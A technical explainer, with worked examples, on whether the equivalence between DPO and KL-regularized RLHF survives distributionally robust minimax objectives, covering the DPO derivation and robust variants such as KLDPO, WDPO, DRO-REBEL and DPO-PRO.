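# Whether minimax robust objectives preserve the equivalence between DPO and KL-regularized RLHF

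## What are DPO, KL-regularized RLHF and a minimax robust objective?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first learns a score for answers and then trains the model to score highly while staying close to its starting point. Under stated conditions, the two methods have the same best model. Both use the comparison data as given. A minimax robust objective instead trains the model against the least favorable data, or the least favorable score, within some range around what the developer has. Whether DPO and RLHF still have the same best model under such an objective depends on what varies within the range.

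### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A prompt, x, is the text a user sends to a model, and a response, y, is text the model may send back. A policy, π, is the model described by the probability π(y|x) that it answers x with y. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already tuned on good example answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response an annotator chose.

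*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline. Response B advises the student to plead lack of time and let the professor cope.

Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators choose A. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for such a split with a reward function r(x,y), a hidden score for each response:

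P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give an even split, a reward gap of log 4 (about 1.39) gives 80 to 20, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 to 5. The logistic formula follows exactly if annotators perceive each reward with an independent random error from the standard Gumbel distribution and pick whichever response looks better.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 give the same predicted labels as rewards of 101.39 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy for RLHF. This is harmless in ordinary training, but not when an adversary picks the reward.

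### RLHF in two stages, DPO in one

RLHF first fits a reward function by minimizing the average logistic loss over the data,

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))],

where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the other one. At a gap of 1.39, each vote for A costs 0.22 and each vote for B costs 1.61. The average over the hundred annotators is 0.50, and no other gap does better.

The second stage holds the fitted reward fixed and looks for the policy that maximizes

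E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the fitted reward is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

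Let π_ref give A and B half the probability each, let β = 1, and set the rewards at 1.39 and 0. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.69 on this objective. Always answering A also scores 0.69, because the penalty cancels the gain in reward. The best policy answers A 80 percent of the time and scores 0.92. This share matches the annotators' share only because the reference policy is even and β = 1; at β = 0.5 the best share is 94 percent. For any fixed reward, the optimum has a closed form, and DPO relies on this fact. Computing the optimum requires a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible for a real language model, so developers approach it by sampling from the model and adjusting it with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

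DPO does without the separate reward model and without the sampling. It minimizes the first-stage loss directly over policies, with the implicit reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in the place of r:

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

In the example, a policy that answers A 80 percent of the time has implicit rewards log 1.6 and log 0.4. They differ by log 4, the gap that best fits the labels, so DPO has the same optimum as the two stages of RLHF.

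### What "equivalent" means

DPO and RLHF are equivalent here if they have the same optimal policies. This means that the policies minimizing the DPO loss are exactly those obtained by solving RLHF's second stage for every reward function that minimizes the first-stage loss. Both procedures use the same data, π_ref and β, and both search over all policies that spread their probability over the responses π_ref can produce.

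Equivalence in this sense does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives it for annotators with differing preferences, provided that β in DPO equals the weight on the KL penalty in RLHF. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people each rank three answers consistently, but majorities of two prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, so the model does not hold. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best-fitting reward scores all three answers the same, and both procedures return π_ref unchanged.

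PPO and DPO can end up with different models even when their objectives share an optimum, because PPO learns from fresh samples and DPO from a fixed list of pairs. Their benchmark scores can differ too. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a test on dialogue data in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the PPO model's answer in 42 percent of cases and the DPO model's in 30 percent, with ties in the rest. The test compares two trained networks, which may not be close to their optima.

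The same tutorial calls DPO and RLHF "not equivalent" because their optima can differ. In its example, π_ref gives two responses probability one half each and a third response zero, and the data contain one comparison, between the first two. Any policy that gives the losing response zero probability minimizes the DPO loss, even one that mostly produces the third response. The KL penalty in RLHF rules out a policy like that. The requirement that policies only produce responses that π_ref can produce excludes this case, but it also narrows the equivalence claim.

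Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use "equivalence" differently. They compare DPO on fixed winner–loser pairs with RLHF on the true reward, and find that a bad enough reference policy leaves the RLHF optimum favoring the worse response. For example, if π_ref gives the better response, A, only 5 percent of the time, then with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1.39, the optimal policy gives A only 17 percent of the time. That is a serious defect, but the same policy minimizes the DPO loss when 80 percent of the labels favor A, so the two optima still coincide.

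### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization drops the assumption that the training data come from the right distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field, whose beginnings they trace to a 1958 study of how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The developer starts from a nominal distribution P, typically the observed data, and draws a ball of radius ρ around it. This ball is the ambiguity set U. An adversary may replace P with any distribution Q in U, and the developer solves

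min over models of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss].

The adversary is a mathematical device and stands for no hostile person. At radius zero the problem is ordinary training again.

In the example of the hundred annotators, suppose an adversary can shift the labels by up to ten percentage points, so that the share for A lies anywhere between 70 and 90 percent. With the fitted gap of 1.39, the loss is highest at 70 percent, where it rises from 0.50 to 0.64. The robust solution shrinks the gap to log(7/3), about 0.85. This lowers the worst-case loss from 0.64 to 0.61 but raises the loss on the observed labels from 0.50 to 0.53.

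Four measures of distance supply most of the balls in this literature:

- A KL ball limits the average log-ratio between the probabilities under Q and under P, with the average taken under Q.
- A total variation ball limits the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to any event.
- A chi-squared ball limits the average squared deviation of the ratio Q/P from one, with the average taken under P.
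- A Wasserstein ball limits the cheapest cost of reshaping P into Q, as if each were a pile of sand and every move had a price.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the choice of ambiguity set, and not only its size, determines which shifts a robust version of DPO covers. KL and chi-squared balls can only reweight comparisons that P already contains, whereas a Wasserstein ball can move probability to comparisons that nobody collected. A total variation ball can too, though most papers restrict it to reweighting.

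### What the adversary controls, and why anyone would want one

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the distribution of a comparison as the product of the probabilities of the prompt, each of the two responses, and the label. An adversary could shift any of these factors. Shifted labels represent annotator error or disagreement, shifted prompts represent new tasks, and shifted response pairs represent comparisons between another model's outputs. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, add the mix of annotator groups but do not shift the response pairs, reasoning that an offline dataset fixes them.

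An adversary can also leave the data unchanged and choose the reward that scores the policy from a set of candidates. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, attribute a version of this idea to earlier work by Fisch and colleagues, but object that it is unclear how to choose that set.

One practical reason for robustness is that annotators are noisy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to items similar enough that the scores should match. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36 percent in the PluriHarms dataset. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The errors are also skewed in one direction, with the less consistent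 half of the PluriHarms annotators giving harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. A noise model with symmetric errors misses that pattern, but an ambiguity set can include it if the radius is large enough.

Careful people also disagree. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 sampled comparisons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement often reflects differing values or readings of a text and should not count as mere measurement error. It cites PRISM, which covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. A single reward fitted to the pooled labels tends to follow the majority, so a model can do badly in a region where the minority view prevails.

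Xu and colleagues note that the eventual users can also differ from the annotators in geography, language and social trends, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in the annotators' own labels over time. A minimax objective offers a guarantee against such shifts only to the extent that the ambiguity set contains them. It cannot detect labels that were systematically wrong from the start.

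### Worst-case loss and worst-case return

"Robust" can describe two different optimization problems. The worst-case preference loss is

max over Q in U of E_Q[−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))].

Robust reward modeling finds the reward function r that minimizes the worst-case loss, and the ordinary second stage of RLHF can follow. Robust DPO finds the policy that minimizes the same loss, with the implicit reward in place of r. In both cases, the adversary picks the comparisons whose labels the learner must predict.

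The worst-case return belongs to the second stage. For a set R of possible rewards it is

min over r in R of E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

and the developer looks for the policy that makes it as large as possible. Here the adversary responds to the policy itself, by choosing the reward under which that policy fares worst. Mandal and colleagues treat both stages in one paper, with a worst case over data for the reward and then a worst case over prompts for the policy. Their second problem holds the fitted reward fixed, so it differs from a worst case over rewards.

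The two problems can have different answers in the example of the hundred annotators. If the share of labels for A lies between 70 and 90 percent, the reward gap lies between 0.85 and 2.20. With β still 1 and the same even reference policy, minimizing the worst-case preference loss gives a gap of 0.85 and a policy that answers A 70 percent of the time. For the worst-case return, the best policy depends on which reward is fixed. If B's reward is fixed at zero and A's varies, the adversary makes A's reward as small as possible, and the best policy again answers A 70 percent of the time. If A's reward is fixed at zero and B's varies below it, the adversary makes B's reward as low as possible, so the gap becomes 2.20 and the best policy answers A 90 percent of the time.

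The two conventions describe the same range of preferences, so no number of comparisons could tell them apart. The worst-case preference loss is the same under both because it contains only reward differences, but the worst-case return depends on which convention the developer adopts. Whether the equivalence holds depends on which of these two quantities the objective uses. If the adversary chooses the data, the objective is still the kind of loss that DPO rewrites in terms of policies, but if the adversary chooses the reward used for scoring, that reward depends on the policy being evaluated.

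## Which steps of the DPO derivation use the closed-form optimum?

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO in four steps, and the first two use the closed-form optimum. The first step finds the best policy for a fixed reward, and the second solves that result for the reward. The third rewrites the preference loss in terms of policies, and the last minimizes it. An adversary that changes the loss therefore affects a different part of the derivation than one that changes the reward used for scoring.

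In the example used for all four steps, 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, π_ref assigns each response probability 0.5, and β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Reward modeling fits a reward gap of log(7/3), or 0.847, between A and B, so we can give A a reward of 0.847 and B a reward of zero.

### Step 1: Find the best policy for a fixed reward

It is enough to consider one prompt, because an unrestricted policy can set its answer probabilities for each prompt separately. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

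E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π(y|x)].

The numerator is the reference probability of a response times a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not usually add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and dividing by it produces a policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

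Now replace the numerator in the objective by Z(x) π_r(y|x). The term log Z(x) comes out of the sum, since it is the same for every response, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r).

The policy π appears only in the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π_r is the unique optimum, and the objective's value there is β log Z(x).

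In the example, exp(0.847/0.1) is about 4,784 and Z is about 2,392. The best policy answers A 99.98 percent of the time and B about once in 4,800 answers, although 30 percent of the annotators preferred B. It scores 0.778, while π_ref scores 0.424. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the best policy would answer A 84 percent of the time.

This step requires a reward that stays fixed while the policy varies. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states this condition explicitly, because otherwise Z(x) is not a constant and minimizing the KL term alone is not enough. The condition fails, for example, if A's reward is one minus the policy's probability of answering A and B's reward is zero. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses A and B equally often, exactly one policy is the closed-form optimum for the reward it induces,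 and it answers A about 60 percent of the time. That policy scores 0.22 on the KL-regularized objective, which is lower than the 0.25 scored by answering A half the time.

The same paper requires Z to be finite and the policies to put positive probability on the same responses as π_ref. π_r must also be among the policies the developer can choose. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) therefore states the result for a tabular policy, which has a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A neural network of limited size may be unable to represent π_r.

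### Step 2: Solve for the reward

Taking logarithms of the closed-form optimum and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward of π_r. The second, β log Z, depends on the prompt but not on the response. In the example β log Z is 0.778, so the implicit rewards are 0.069 for A and −0.778 for B. Both are lower than the fitted rewards by the same amount, so the gap between them is still 0.847.

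The inversion leads to a one-to-one correspondence. On one side are the policies that give every response positive probability, provided that π_ref does so too. On the other are the finite reward functions, with two of them counted as the same if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Three checks prove it:

- Adding c(x) to a reward multiplies both the numerator of π_r and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). The factor cancels, so rewards that count as the same have the same optimal policy.
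- If two rewards have the same optimal policy, the inversion gives them the same first term. They can differ only in β log Z(x), so they count as the same.
- Every policy π with full support is the optimum for some reward, namely its own implicit reward. With that reward, Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is one, and the closed form returns π.

The last check also shows that DPO uses the member of each family of rewards for which Z(x) = 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family has only one such member.

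Full support matters because a policy that never gives some response could be optimal only if that response had a reward of minus infinity. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the map from rewards to optimal policies as surjective, meaning that it reaches every policy. With finite rewards, this is true only if policies that give any response zero probability are excluded.

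Being the closed-form optimum for some reward therefore doesn't distinguish one full-support policy from another. For example, π_ref is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. The implicit reward changes with the policy during DPO training, so each intermediate policy with full support is optimal for its own implicit reward. Only the preference loss can identify the reward that fits the data.

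The inversion also relies on the KL penalty. Suppose the developer instead penalized the chi-squared divergence of the policy from π_ref. With β = 1 and two responses, A and B, that are equally likely under π_ref, the optimal policy always answers A once A's reward exceeds B's by 4. Reward gaps of 4 and 10 then give the same optimal policy, so the policy no longer determines the reward. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) gives a condition for penalties that avoid this problem. The KL divergence satisfies it in either direction, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence related to KL. Chi-squared and total variation do not, because under them the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability.

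### Step 3: Put the policy into the preference loss

The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction in the Bradley–Terry model removes it:

r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) = β log(π_r(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π_r(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x)).

This step removes Z(x), the sum over all possible responses, from the DPO loss. If annotators had compared answers to two different prompts, x and x′, the term β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′) would remain. Z would also remain in a loss that used absolute scores. For rankings of several answers to one prompt, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer, and Z cancels from each choice.

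Putting the right-hand side into the reward-fitting loss L gives the DPO loss, so

L(r) = L_DPO(π_r).

This equality holds for every finite reward function, including those that fit the data badly. In the example, a reward gap of 0.847 and the policy that answers A 99.98 percent of the time both have a loss of 0.611. A gap of zero and π_ref both have a loss of 0.693. The substitution requires only that the loss depend on the reward through differences between responses to the same prompt.

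Yang and colleagues argue that the optimal policy must also give the preferred response the higher probability, but the algebra does not use this requirement. By their own formula, the optimal policy's log-odds for the better response equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, whether the result is positive or negative. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gave the better response only 5 percent of the time, the log-odds rise by 1.39 but stay negative. DPO's formula uses that rise to correctly predict that 80 percent of labels favor the better response.

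### Step 4: Minimize over policies

If a reward r minimizes L, then π_r minimizes the DPO loss among policies with full support. Otherwise, some such policy would have a lower DPO loss than π_r, and its implicit reward would have a lower value of L than r does. Conversely, if a policy with full support minimizes the DPO loss, then its implicit reward minimizes L by the same argument.

In the example, DPO fits one number, the difference between log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and log(π(B)/π_ref(B)). The loss is lowest when β times this difference equals 0.847, so the difference is 8.47. With an even reference policy, the optimal policy again answers A 99.98 percent of the time. This policy is extreme because β is small, and RLHF has the same optimum.

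This argument requires that a best-fitting reward exists, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof of the equivalence. If all 100 annotators chose A, a larger reward gap in A's favor would always fit better, so no finite reward would be best.

The best-fitting reward may not be unique. If a third possible response appears in no comparison, the data don't constrain its reward, and the DPO loss doesn't constrain its probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of such an infinite family of solutions for a related loss. Both procedures still have the same set of optimal policies, so they remain equivalent in the sense used here, but two training runs may end at different policies in that set.

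In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the result directly. They used generators that produce single numbers instead of text, so they could compute the closed-form optimum and compare it with what training produced. They drew pairs of samples from each of four pretrained generators, labeled them with the Bradley–Terry model under a known reward, and minimized an approximation of the DPO loss. All four ended with a KL divergence of about 0.003 from the closed-form optimum. This is good evidence that the closed-form optimum minimizes the loss, though samples can cover a one-dimensional space far more easily than the space of possible texts.

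### Other losses on reward differences

The correspondence between rewards and policies does not depend on the logistic function, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes before applying DPO to comparisons that can end in a tie. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule for a reward fitted by minimizing the average of f(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where f is any function. Replacing the reward difference with β times the log-ratio gap gives a loss on policies whose global minimizer is the KL-regularized optimum for the fitted reward.

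Some of these losses already have names in preference training. The squared loss gives IPO (identity preference optimization), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, and the hinge loss gives the main part of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The exponential loss had no counterpart when Tang and colleagues wrote. Applied to the running example, with 70 percent of labels for A, β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the four losses give these optima:

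| Loss | f(t) | Reward gap | Log-ratio gap | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.847 | 8.47 | 99.98% |
| Squared (IPO) | (t − 1)² | 0.400 | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − t) | 1.000 | 10.00 | 99.995% |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | 0.424 | 4.24 | 98.6% |

The losses give different rewards, and therefore different policies. But in each row, fitting the reward with that loss and then solving the RL problem gives the same policy as minimizing the rewritten loss directly. The reward gap has the Bradley–Terry meaning, under which a gap of 0.847 predicts 70 percent of labels for A, only in the logistic row.

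Tang and colleagues caution that training may stop before it reaches the global minimum of the loss. In a toy model with one parameter, they show that gradient descent on a squared penalty computed from the data can leave the KL divergence high.

### Where an adversary can enter

The adversary enters at step 3 in the worst-case preference loss and at step 1 in the worst-case return. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) states both objectives for a population divided into groups.

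An adversary at the preference loss acts after the step that solves for the reward in terms of the policy, and it leaves the reward in the RL problem fixed. Z cancels within each comparison, regardless of how often that comparison occurs.

An adversary in the RL problem can undermine step 1. In Ramesh and colleagues' version, the prompt includes the name of the group, so the reward for each prompt and response stays fixed even though the adversary picks the group. If the adversary can instead change the reward for the same prompt and response after seeing the policy, r and Z both depend on π. A policy with full support that solves this problem is still the closed-form optimum for its own implicit reward, but the plain DPO loss leads to that policy only if that implicit reward also best fits the preference data.

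## Does an adversary over the preference data break the change of variables?

The change of variables still holds when an adversary picks the preference data, provided that the adversary's ambiguity set does not depend on the policy. Fitting a reward function by minimizing its worst-case preference loss over that set, then running ordinary KL-regularized RL, gives the same optimal policies as robust DPO, which minimizes the same loss applied to the policy's implicit reward.

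### The proof

Take any finite reward r and its closed-form optimum π_r. As in plain DPO, each comparison has the same reward gap, and so the same loss, under r as under the implicit reward of π_r. It follows that the two average losses agree for every distribution Q. If they agree for every Q in U, their maxima over U agree too:

F(r) = F_DPO(π_r),

where F_DPO(π) stands for F at the implicit reward of π.

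The last step of the argument for plain DPO then still holds with F in place of L. If a reward minimizes F, its closed-form optimal policy minimizes F_DPO among full-support policies, and if a full-support policy minimizes F_DPO, its implicit reward minimizes F.

The worst distribution in U usually changes during training, since the adversary puts weight on comparisons where the current loss is high. This does not affect the proof, which only requires U itself to stay fixed. The losses under r and π_r are equal on every comparison, so the same distributions in U are worst for both.

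The proof does not require U to be convex, the Bradley–Terry model to be true, or the order of the minimum and maximum to be interchangeable. It also covers adversaries that reweight prompts or groups of annotators. It does require three things of the comparisons and the loss:

- Both responses in every comparison must answer the same prompt, or Z(x) does not cancel.
- π_ref must give every response in those comparisons positive probability, or the implicit reward is undefined. A Wasserstein ball could violate this condition, because it can include responses that nobody collected.
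- F must have a minimizer. An adversary can help here. If all 100 annotators choose A, plain DPO has no finite optimum, but if the adversary may flip up to a tenth of the labels, the best gap is log 9, or 2.20.

The adversary is absent from the RL stage, so robust DPO corresponds to robust reward modeling followed by non-robust RL. Its guarantee covers how well the implicit reward predicts labels anywhere in U, but not how much reward the policy earns in the worst case.

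### KLDPO and WDPO

Xu and colleagues place the ambiguity set around the joint distribution P of prompts, responses and labels. In their setup, both responses come from a fixed policy, usually the model before preference training, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They propose two robust losses, KLDPO with a KL ball and WDPO with a Wasserstein ball:

L_KL(θ) = max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(z;θ)]

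L_W(θ) = max over Q with W_p(Q,P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(z;θ)]

Here z is one labeled comparison, θ stands for the policy's parameters, ℓ is the DPO loss on z, and W_p is the Wasserstein distance of order p. Neither ball depends on θ, so the proof applies to both losses.

For a KL ball, the worst-case adversary multiplies the probability of each comparison by a factor proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the comparison's loss, so high-loss comparisons get more weight. In theory, the radius ρ determines the temperature τ, but in their algorithm Xu and colleagues set τ by hand and recompute the weights at every step. For Llama models, they used values of τ between 0.005 and 0.1. At τ = 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight.

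Fixing τ turns the limit on the adversary into a price. If each gradient step treats the weights as constants, the algorithm minimizes

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] − τ KL(Q‖P) = τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

This loss still depends on the reward only through gaps between responses to the same prompt, so the equivalence carries over to the algorithm. Its effect on one pair is easy to work out. If a share q of the labels favors A, the best reward gap minimizes

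q σ(g)^(−1/τ) + (1 − q) σ(−g)^(−1/τ),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

g = τ/(1 + τ) × log(q/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.7 and τ = 1, the gap falls from 0.847 to 0.424. If the data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, every gap shrinks by the same factor. The closed-form optimum depends only on r/β, so in this idealized case plain DPO with a stronger KL penalty, β(1 + 1/τ) instead of β, reaches the same policy as KLDPO.

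Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so q is 0 or 1 and the formula gives no finite gap. The exponential weights then matter mainly because a network of limited size cannot fit every comparison equally well, and the weights affect which errors it reduces. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* also applies distributionally robust optimization to DPO, partly to handle mislabeled pairs.

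The Wasserstein worst case has no comparably simple form. Xu and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data:

average of ℓ(z_i;θ) + ρ × √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ(z_i;θ)‖²).

Moving a comparison a short distance can raise its loss by roughly the distance times the size of the gradient. When p = 2 and the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, the minimum of this approximation matches the minimum worst-case loss up to an error of order 1/n. The gradient of the DPO loss is large when a small change to the text would change the reward gap a lot, especially if the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

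The code differs from this formula only in penalizing the squared gradient norm without the square root. Xu and colleagues dropped the root because small batches made the square root of the average noisy. They justify the change as an upper bound, because √x is less than x when x exceeds one. When x is below one, the inequality reverses, and the penalty in the code is weaker than the one in the theory.

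### How fast the robust estimates converge

Xu and colleagues also bound the distance between the parameters learned from n comparisons and those that minimize the same robust loss with unlimited data. Their bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for both WDPO and KLDPO, compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and 4 times as much for plain DPO. The result applies to log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features apart from a normalizing term, and assumes that every distribution in the ball contains sufficiently varied comparisons.

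The slower rate comes from the method of proof. For plain DPO, the proof works with the gradient of the average loss at the optimum. The gradient of a maximum over distributions is harder to handle, so the robust proof bounds the error in the loss, which is of order n^(−1/2), and then takes a square root to bound the error in the parameters. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could restore the faster rate.

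Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, identify a missing step in this proof. The proof shows that the loss converges for any one fixed choice of parameters, then applies the result to parameters that depend on the data, which requires a bound that holds for all parameters at once. They supply such a bound for their own related method, and later improve its rate to n^(−1/2). In their introduction they extend the faster rate to WDPO and KLDPO, but in their discussion they say the extension to DPO losses depends on assumptions that still need checking. The n^(−1/4) rate is therefore only an upper bound on the error, and robust DPO may well converge faster.

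The equivalence holds at any sample size. When the ball is centered on the observed comparisons, robust DPO has exactly the same optimal policies as robust reward modeling on those comparisons followed by KL-regularized RL.

### When the ambiguity set moves with the policy

WDPO as implemented may fail the condition that U stays fixed. A Wasserstein ball requires a distance between texts, but a language model receives text as integer codes, which have no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues therefore take the gradient at the output of the model's embedding layer, which turns each code into a vector. They don't describe freezing this layer. If it trains with the rest of the model, the distances between texts, and therefore the ball, change during training.

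The penalty then no longer depends on the policy alone. A network could double its embeddings and compensate in later layers, leaving every output probability the same. The gradient at the embeddings would halve, and the squared penalty would fall to a quarter. Two networks with the same policy, and hence the same implicit reward, would have different losses, so no loss on rewards could match both. The effect may be small, because the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the embeddings may have barely moved. Freezing the embedding layer would keep the distance fixed, but the penalty would still cover only small changes to the text, since labels have no embedding.

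Suppose the adversary chooses from a set U(π) that depends on the policy. Robust reward modeling happens before RL, when there is no trained policy to determine the set. One could fit the reward r against U(π_r), where π_r is the closed-form optimal policy for r, which restores the equality by definition. But the reward loss would then depend on π_ref and β, and reward fitting would no longer be a separate stage. If reward modeling instead uses a fixed set, robust DPO and robust RLHF can have different optima.

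This can happen even at radius zero if the comparisons come from the policy itself. Let A and B be the only responses, with β = 1, an even reference policy and 70 percent of labels for A. Robust reward modeling on a fixed dataset leads to a policy that answers A 70 percent of the time. Now suppose that each comparison consists of two independent samples from the policy under training. The two samples are sometimes identical, in which case the label is a coin flip and the loss is log 2. If the policy answers A with probability p, the samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected loss is

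log 2 − 2p(1 − p) × [log 2 + 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)].

This is lowest at p ≈ 0.67. A more even policy makes informative comparisons more frequent, so the optimal policy is somewhat less accurate but produces easier data. If the developer freezes the sampled comparisons before each update, this incentive disappears and the optimum returns to p = 0.70.

Sahu and Wells freeze the data in this way. Their method, DRO-REBEL, works in rounds. In each round it samples two responses per prompt from the current policy π_t, obtains the difference in their rewards, and draws a ball around the resulting data. It then minimizes the worst-case squared error between that difference and

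(1/η) × [log(π(y1|x)/π_t(y1|x)) − log(π(y2|x)/π_t(y2|x))],

where η is a step size. Within a round the ball is fixed, so the change of variables works with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β.

The ball and the reference policy both change from round to round. Even without an adversary, a policy that starts at 50 percent on A, with a reward gap of 0.847 in A's favor and η = 1, puts 70 percent on A after one exact round and 84 percent after two. The final policy therefore need not be the optimum of one robust reward-fitting problem followed by RL with the original π_ref.

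*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) centers its ambiguity sets on the empirical distribution of spans of tokens and uses on-policy training. If the current policy generates those spans, the proof applies at most to an update that holds them fixed.

### DPO-PRO: an adversary that moves only the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object to balls around the whole joint distribution because they let the adversary emphasize unlikely prompts and responses, which could make training too cautious. Developers largely control how they collect prompts and responses, but collecting more data does not eliminate disagreement and inconsistency among annotators. DPO-PRO therefore lets the adversary change only the label probabilities.

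An application to maternal health shows why labels can be uncertain. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) train a model to write reward functions for allocating a limited number of phone calls. A request might be to focus on young mothers with low incomes. The annotator, also a language model, has to judge which of two reward functions better fits the request, but the answer depends on the calling policy each function would produce.

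For each pair, DPO-PRO starts from an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer A to B. The estimate can come from several votes, repeated queries to a language model, or the scores of an existing reward model. The adversary may choose any probability s with

(s − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

which is a chi-squared ball around q. It contains the interval from q − √(ρq(1 − q)) to q + √(ρq(1 − q)), cut off at 0 and 1. The worst case is always an endpoint. If the policy's implicit reward favors A, the adversary makes A as unpopular as the interval allows, and if it favors B, as popular as possible. These intervals do not depend on the policy, so DPO-PRO has the same optimal policies as reward modeling with the same intervals followed by ordinary RL.

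The best reward gap follows from a short calculation. Call the interval [a, b] and the gap between A and B g. If A wins with probability s, the expected logistic loss is

log(1 + e^g) − s g.

For positive g, the adversary picks s = a, and the slope of the worst-case loss is σ(g) − a. For negative g, it picks s = b, and the slope is σ(g) − b. This leaves three cases:

- If a is greater than 1/2, the best gap is log(a/(1 − a)).
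- If b is less than 1/2, the best gap is log(b/(1 − b)).
- If the interval contains 1/2, the loss rises in both directions from zero, so the best gap is zero.

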